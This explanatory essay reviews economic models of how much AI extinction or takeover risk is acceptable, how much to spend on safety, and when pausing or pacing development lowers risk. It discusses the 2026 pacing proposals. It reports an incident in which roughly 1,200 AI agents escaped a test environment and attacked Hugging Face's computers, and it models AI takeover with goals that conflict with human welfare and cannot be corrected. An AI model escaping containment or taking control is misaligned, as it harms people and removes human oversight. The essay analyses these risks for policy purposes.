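| Growth with AI | Lose 80%, then keep the faster growth | Lose 80%, then grow at 2% | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 3.5% | 9% | 6% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 14% | 4.9% |

At 10% growth, even a 50% chance of losing 80% of everything would be acceptable, because after the loss people would catch up with the economy without AI in 20 years. If the disaster also ended the acceleration, they would never catch up, and the acceptable risk would fall to 14%. At 2.5% growth, whether the acceleration survives makes almost no difference because the acceleration is so small.

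In this calculation, extinction is only about three times as bad as losing 80% of consumption, with consumption then growing at 2% a year. That ratio follows from the value Americans place on their own lives and from the discount rate. Someone who cares about people who might live thousands of years from now would set the ratio far higher.

New products may also raise the ceiling on utility, which the formula treats as fixed. Houlden mentions this objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who points out that an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago couldn't have bought antibiotics. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 and growth to 10%, the acceptable extinction risk would be 17% instead of 4.9%. We can't use surveys or market prices to measure how much people would value products that don't exist yet.

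### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases. Jones considers an AI that cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. D falls from 2% to 1.5%, and at 10% growth W rises to 458. The acceptable extinction risk becomes 1 − 325/458, or 29%, about six times what it was without the medical gains. With γ at 3, it is still 26.5%.

Growth contributes almost nothing to this result. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, people should still accept a 26% risk. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as a year lost to extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the choice to heart surgery, in which a patient accepts a high risk of dying during the operation for the chance to live many more years.

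The comparison with surgery fails if the patient can get the same benefit from a safer treatment. Jones assumes that mortality without AI stays at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine could reduce it to 0.75%, the acceptable risk would fall from 29% to 18%. And if narrower AI systems that don't threaten extinction could find the same cures, the medical benefits would be no reason to accept the danger. Jones's result therefore supports accepting the risk only for medical gains that nobody could get more safely.

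### The risk of a takeover

Jones's one-time risk could represent anything that kills everyone. Growiec and Prettner focus on an AI takeover, which they think very fast growth would require. In their model, people who still made the main decisions would slow growth because they think much more slowly than machines. To get the full acceleration, people would have to hand those decisions over to machines, and they could not take them back.

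They break the chance of doom into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start is p₃. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that they come to conflict later and nobody can correct them. Setting all four at 50% gives a 19% chance that AI takes over with goals that conflict with human welfare, either from the start or later. For example, an AI might maximise a measure of consumption that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water. The danger could remain hidden until the AI found a way to produce everything else without fresh water.

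Growiec and Prettner then ask how much of this risk a planner should accept if a takeover raised growth from 1.75% to 30%. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept the takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, it would have to be at least 196 years away. If the hazard kept rising as people consumed more, the planner should never allow the takeover. Under log utility, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction.

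The 0.28% limit is far stricter than anything in Jones's results, mostly because Growiec and Prettner value life much more highly. They set utility at zero where consumption is just enough to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for an average American. Using Jones's value of six years of consumption and changing nothing else would raise the limit to almost 16%. Their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on valuing life more highly than almost anyone does when paying for safety.

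Their estimates of what people should give up to remove the risk hold up better. Under log utility, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. With Jones's value of life, it would still be worth 80%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in this example grows by 30% a year, so people who gave up 87.5% of it would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. Even to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance after 50 years, the planner should give up 25% of consumption.

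### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. The basic argument is that if a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk.

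Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years, that research could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With γ at 2, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

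The recommendation to spend 15.8% of GDP a year looks too high by the paper's own figures. Over ten years it costs almost 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model seems to count ten years of lost consumption as one. If it counted every year in full, the optimal spending in Jones's main example would be zero. A starting risk of about 2.6% would be needed to justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and a 5% risk would justify about 8%.

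Large budgets could still be sensible, since the lower of two median estimates of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers was 5%, though the survey didn't limit the question to the next ten years. Caring about future generations would also raise the amount worth spending. But a 1% risk over a decade isn't enough on its own to support Jones's recommendation in Gilson (2026) that the United States spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

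Nobody knows what that much money would buy. One commenter in the forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) worries that $100 billion a year could do net harm, because many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse. Competition is another obstacle because, as Jones tells Gilson, each laboratory can reason that the others will race ahead regardless, so it may as well join them if it is safer. Laboratories that reason this way will spend less on safety than they would collectively want.

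### Waiting for a lower risk

The limits above compare using AI now with never using it, so a risk below the limit might still be worth reducing first. Suppose AI carries a 4% extinction risk, below the 4.9% limit for 10% growth, and researchers can cut that risk by a tenth each year that AI use is delayed. In Jones's second model with γ at 2, the best plan is to wait about 11 years, until the risk has fallen to 1.3%. Under log utility, the best plan is to start at once, because each year of lost growth reduces welfare more.

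Houlden studied such pauses in a model where the risk continues for as long as people use AI. One example has 30% growth and a hazard of 1% a year, and a six-month pause lowers the hazard to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only if risk aversion was low and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9%. In the best case the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%, while in others it reduced that value by about 0.4%.

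Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause and at first found little reason to pause unless risk aversion or the discount rate was low. He added a correction in August 2025 because his code had returned plans that were better than similar plans but not necessarily the best overall. New code found worthwhile pauses that the old code had missed, so the original results are poor evidence against pausing. Both versions assume that a pause makes AI safer, which would happen only if researchers used the time well.

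### Invented hazards and missing generations

Jones calls his hazard rates of 1% and 2% "completely made up", but under log utility his first model recommends using AI for 40 years at 1% and not at all at 2%. Expert opinion does little to narrow the range. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the probability of doom from below 0.01% to above 95%, and a group of unusually accurate forecasters put it at 0.38%. If γ is 2 and AI brings no medical gains, a 0.38% risk would be acceptable even if AI raised growth only to 2.5%, but a 10% risk would be too high even for infinite growth.

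The risk probably also rises with the gains. Jones points out that an AI able to raise growth to 10% is more likely to be powerful enough to kill everyone. Someone who expects growth of 2.5% and worries about a takeover may be combining the benefits of a weak AI with the risks of a strong one. It makes more sense to estimate the risk separately for each growth rate, which none of these models does.

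Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only growth, caring more about them lowers the acceptable risk, because extinction destroys more. In Jones's example of infinite growth with γ at 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future values the additional people.

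*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a pseudonymous blog post, tests how much the acceptable risk depends on counting people this way. In the original version, with infinite growth and halved mortality, that risk is about 30%. It rises to 52% if AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2%, because welfare grows in proportion to the number of people. If each additional person counts for less as the population grows, the acceptable risk is 36% under one formula and 8% under another. Choosing between those formulas is an ethical question that economic data can't settle.

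In the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, one commenter objects that the paper also ignores digital people, who might copy themselves and find uses for wealth that humans never would. The commenter thinks that leaving out the vast future they could have greatly understates the loss from extinction. But including digital people would also make success more valuable, so it would not necessarily lower the acceptable risk.

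Many people would also object to how Jones's planner counts deaths. In his models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of one person in ten. Each individual faces the same danger in both cases, but only extinction leaves nobody to rebuild or have children. Jones accepts that people who see a difference may want stricter limits.

Stricter limits would also make sense if society has to take the risk more than once. A 30% risk may look acceptable for a single decision about AI, but if people accepted it for each of five new generations of AI, humanity would have a 17% chance of surviving all five.

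## Would slower deployment make growth safer, or only later?

Slowing AI makes growth safer only if the extra time lowers the chance of a disaster or the damage it does. Otherwise people face the same danger later and lose income while they wait. They may face more danger, because nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and the AI models already in use remain dangerous when progress stops. Much of the disagreement is about how much a year of safety work can achieve, which nobody has measured.

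### What extra time can change

Suppose AI will go through five more generations, and training each one carries a 4% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Training a generation every two years instead of every year would delay that risk without reducing it.

If safety researchers cut the danger of training a new generation of models by a fifth each year, a slower pace lowers the total risk from training. But models already in use may also be dangerous. If they add a 1% risk every year until the fifth generation can defend people against them, a slower pace exposes people to that risk for more years.

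| Source of danger | A generation every year | A generation every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Each new generation adds a 4% risk | 18% | 18% |
| The same, but safety work cuts that risk by a fifth each year | 10% | 6% |
| Models in use add a 1% risk every year | 5% | 10% |

If the dangers in the last two rows are both present, the total is about 15% at either speed, so the safety work produces no net reduction in risk.

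The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these dangers in a 2014 book. Step risk comes with each advance, however long the advance takes, while state risk continues for as long as people live with a given technology.

### When standing still is dangerous

Jones's models assume that a world without AI has no extinction risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) assume instead that some dangerous technology already exists. If it carries a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years, and the chance falls towards zero over longer periods. The harm they model is permanent, either extinction or a lasting collapse in human welfare.

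For state risk, the total hazard people face on the way from one level of technology to another is

H = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA

Here A is the level of technology, h(A) is the yearly hazard at that level, and v(A) is the speed at which technology improves. Doubling the speed at every level halves H because people spend half as long at each level, even though the yearly hazard may rise in the meantime.

Faster progress can also bring safeguards sooner and, by making people richer, make them willing to pay more for safety. With Jones's value of life and a risk aversion (γ) of 2, an average American with 40 years left would give up about 2% of a year's consumption to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Someone ten times as rich would give up about 22%. Under log utility the share rises only from 2.4% to 3.3%, so this effect depends on the value of extra consumption falling quickly as people get richer.

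In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call the result an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to clean up. Suppose people will pay to remove the danger once they are ten times as rich, and the hazard averages 0.3% a year until then. At 2% growth, reaching that wealth takes 115 years and the total risk is 29%. At 10% growth, it takes 23 years and the total risk is 7%. The yearly hazard would have to be five times as high at the faster rate for the total risk to be 29%.

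Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both income and safety.

### Where faster stops being safer

Faster deployment does not reduce step risk and may increase it, since developers in a hurry might, for example, test each model less. Suppose models in use add 1% a year to the total hazard, and training each new generation adds 0.25% multiplied by the number of generations per year. The hazard per generation is then 1.25% at one generation a year, 1% at two, 1.25% at four and 2.1% at eight. In this example, an industry releasing eight generations a year should slow down, although stopping would be worse.

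The result also requires the acceleration to be "sector-neutral", meaning that it speeds up safeguards as much as dangers. AI might instead speed up virus design right away, while vaccines still go through trials at the old pace. People would then face new viruses sooner without getting vaccines any sooner.

Wealth alone may not produce safety either. Growiec and Prettner say the Kuznets curve can fail if countries don't coordinate. If each country hopes that others will pay to reduce a worldwide danger, all can become rich and still spend too little on reducing it. Aschenbrenner warned in the paper's original draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable in the end if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and useful ideas for safety research quickly run out.

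Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the speed of technology as a whole. If AI is itself the main new danger and most of its risk comes with each advance, their result gives little reason to speed up AI. *AI acceleration*, a post about their paper in the newsletter Faster, Please!, goes well beyond what they show by calling faster AI "the solution to AI risk" in its title.

### Learning by using AI and learning by waiting

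Acemoglu and Lensman's long delays depend partly on people learning about harm simply by waiting. In the model of Joshua Gans, people learn only by using AI. It has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each, and if it turns out to be harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. Using AI everywhere in the first period reveals for certain whether it is harmful. Let μ be the chance that it is, and let β be the weight people give to the second period compared with the first. If they can stop using AI afterwards, they should use it everywhere from the start as long as

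μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

(The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its derivation leads to a plus.) Suppose the damage is three times the benefit and β is 0.95. If people learned nothing from using AI, it would be worth using only when the chance of harm was below 33%. Since they do learn, the limit rises to 49%, because the information they gain can justify one bad period.

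Learning by use is riskier if adoption cannot be reversed. With the same numbers, immediate use across the whole economy is best only when the chance of harm is below about 20%. If the chance is one in three, it is best to start with about half of the economy. Some early use can therefore make sense even when it can't be undone, because it shows whether the rest of the economy should follow.

This argument works only if people survive the harm and recognise it. Gans mainly discusses misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks. If a trial caused extinction, nobody would be left to act on what it revealed.

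Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that people learn in both ways and that nobody can scale the technology back. A regulator could, for example, cap the share of medical scans read by AI at a tenth this year and raise the cap to three tenths next year if no new harm appears. A firm would pay nothing to expand up to the cap but could not exceed it. If it chose to expand more slowly, it would probably have seen a warning sign or be waiting for more information, and its caution would protect the public too. A firm that wanted to exceed the cap might be ignoring harm to others.

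They prove that this adjustable speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the firm privately knows and however far its interests differ from society's, within the limits of their model. They also prove that it is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace later. In an extension of the model, waiting also gives people time to repair the harm, and repair gets harder as the technology spreads. The proofs support this type of rule but not any particular speed, so the regulator still has to judge how dangerous the next step is.

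### Waiting while people die

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how many of those deaths AI far more capable than people might prevent. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now lengthens the average life when

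(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or when p is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets the danger fall as safety work advances. In his basic set-up, each year of waiting gives people alive today a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. If safety work cuts the danger by a tenth each year, they should stop waiting once it reaches about 19%, which takes nine years starting from 50%. If safety work halves the danger each year, the best wait is about four years, because the danger soon becomes very small. If it cuts the danger by only 1% a year, waiting is not worth it. Discounting the future lengthens the wait in these cases, because it shrinks the value of the centuries people hope to gain. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favours developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use.

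All these results count only people alive today. Bostrom says in an introduction to the paper that he left out the goal of minimising existential risk for future generations. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait much longer. Suppose other existential dangers amount to 0.2% a year, and a successful superintelligence would end them. If p starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 31 years instead of nine.

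In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this sort of argument for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The argument is uncomfortable partly because Bostrom's basic rule compares only average lifespans. That rule would permit killing nearly 97 people in every 100 so that the others could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would reject.

Delay also reduces income, though for extinction risks this matters less than the lives lost to delay. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2 and AI raising growth to 10%, postponing a 4% extinction risk by a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to about 3.9% or less. For someone who consumes half the American average, the risk has to fall to 3.7%, because poorer people need the growth more. If AI would also halve mortality, the risk has to fall to 3.4% even for the average American.

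### When nobody knows what safety work achieves

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a useful rule for short pauses. A month's pause lowers total risk when

m × A > w

where m is the share of later danger that a month of safety work removes, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of living with current models for that month. Pausing therefore pays when safety work is productive, most of the danger lies ahead, and today's models are fairly safe.

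Gan applies the model to the 18 months in which AI might go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The numbers come from forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a research group whose worked example puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are far lower. At the start of the 18 months, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a pause removes far more danger than it adds. After almost 16 months, a pause with the same rate of learning increases the danger overall, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard is left to prevent.

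A regulator might want to promise both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than a year. To meet the limit in Gan's scenario, safety researchers would have to reduce the final model's hazard by a factor of 57. That would take at least 17 of the 30 available months, even with all of a laboratory's computing power. If safety research turned out less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

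One plan that Gan shows would work starts with a year devoted entirely to safety research. The laboratory then develops its models at the original speed, using chips added in the meantime, and puts its spare computing power into safety. The plan still works if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, with an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. However, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research would be at least as productive as assumed, customers could lose as little as 4.1%.

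Slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In the same scenario, limiting the computing power for research stretches the 18 months to 30 and raises that chance by 5 percentage points. Requiring laboratories to do AI research with older models raises it by 17 points, because the delay comes late, when the models in use are most dangerous. An early one-year pause still lowers it by 5 points, because the laboratory has more chips afterwards and passes through the dangerous levels faster. But that benefit could disappear if sudden progress is more dangerous than steady progress.

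### Why companies may race anyway

A company can prefer racing to dropping out even when it expects a net loss. Suppose two companies are building an AI worth 20 to the winner, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If both race, there is a 25% chance of catastrophe, and each company's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100, or −17.5. If one drops out, the other's work still carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, so the company that dropped out has an expected payoff of −20. Each therefore keeps racing as long as the other does, although both would be better off if neither built the AI.

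*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the industry faster and the result more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AI with general human-level ability has a negative expected value for them. Limits on resources, binding commitments, mergers or a cautious public competitor help only in some circumstances.

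Selfishness makes the problem worse. In a simpler model, Binder (2021) finds that people who mainly value their own survival should accept more risk from AI than humanity as a whole should. Safety methods may then not reduce existential risk, because these people respond by launching AI sooner.

Companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 because its new model, Astra, was very good at hacking. But according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers couldn't tell whether it was safe. If companies promised each other to slow down, US courts could treat the promise as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output, the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements*.

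### The pacing proposals of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives two reasons to make AI models more capable at a slower pace. The first is that AI now helps to build its successors. The second is an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He wants independent evaluators inside every AI company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with China.

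The essay discusses recoverable and permanent harm together. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $300 billion is about 1% of US GDP. If AI were about to raise annual growth from 2% to 10%, the extra growth would make up for a lasting loss that large in about six weeks, while a one-year delay would leave output almost 8% lower. The case for delaying by a year or two therefore depends mainly on what more capable agents might do later, especially if people could no longer regain control.

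*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", which amounts to assuming that safety work is highly productive. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it.

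The AI Futures Project is explicitly concerned with permanent harm, and its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers four options. The government could temporarily halt improvements, reserve most computing power for customers and safety research, allow only older models to do AI research, or cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. In the paper's worked example, the cap lowers the chance of a takeover from 75% to about 40%. The figures are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about them.

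The suggested cap of 1% a month on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe still allows a high total risk. Three companies at the cap would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe over 18 months and a 60% chance over 30 months. Because a monthly cap allows more total risk the longer development takes, a slowdown also needs a limit on the total.

The AI Futures Project's more ambitious *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A long agreement would give safety researchers much more time than a single country's lead would. But if it collapsed, unused chips could allow a sudden burst of progress, which might raise step risk.

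### The risk of slowing down badly

Even people who take the dangers seriously may doubt that governments can slow AI well. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not sure that the benefits of slowing it outweigh the costs, partly because badly designed rules could make things worse. They favour preparations that would be useful anyway, such as better government expertise and technology for checking whether others are keeping an agreement. This makes sense if we don't know how productive safety work is, because preparation keeps the option of slowing down without giving up much growth now.

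Another objection is that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models. A US slowdown would give them less to copy, so it might shrink the lead less than people fear. American regulators would still face a deadline, and Gan's results show how easily a deadline can conflict with a strict limit on risk.

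Governments may also refuse to support a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the one Amodei had called for, and that China criticised it as a "Cold War playbook". If only the most careful companies slow down, others may catch up before safety research has produced much.

### Slowing new models without slowing their use

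Deployment and development do not have to slow down together. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models while people kept finding new uses for existing ones. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likewise argues that today's AI could support years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. That is plausible, since people still use AI for only a small part of what it can do. But today's AI would probably not be enough to meet the fastest growth forecasts, which depend on AI learning many more tasks.

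If most of the danger comes with each new model, slowing the use of old ones in offices and schools gives up income for little protection. If the danger comes from models already in use, restricting them could help, but delaying their successors would help only if those were dangerous too. If AI is dangerous mainly because people can no longer work without it, slower adoption would help even if every new model were perfectly obedient.

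A laboratory could also move computing power from customers to safety research without delaying new models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a laboratory that makes most of this shift early. In the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 51%, and customers receive 11.5% less service over the 18 months. When the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the risk is within one percentage point of what it is under the best rule Gan tested that also slowed the development of new models. Like the other results, this one depends on safety research being productive. If the research fails, people lose some services for a year and a half rather than years of progress.
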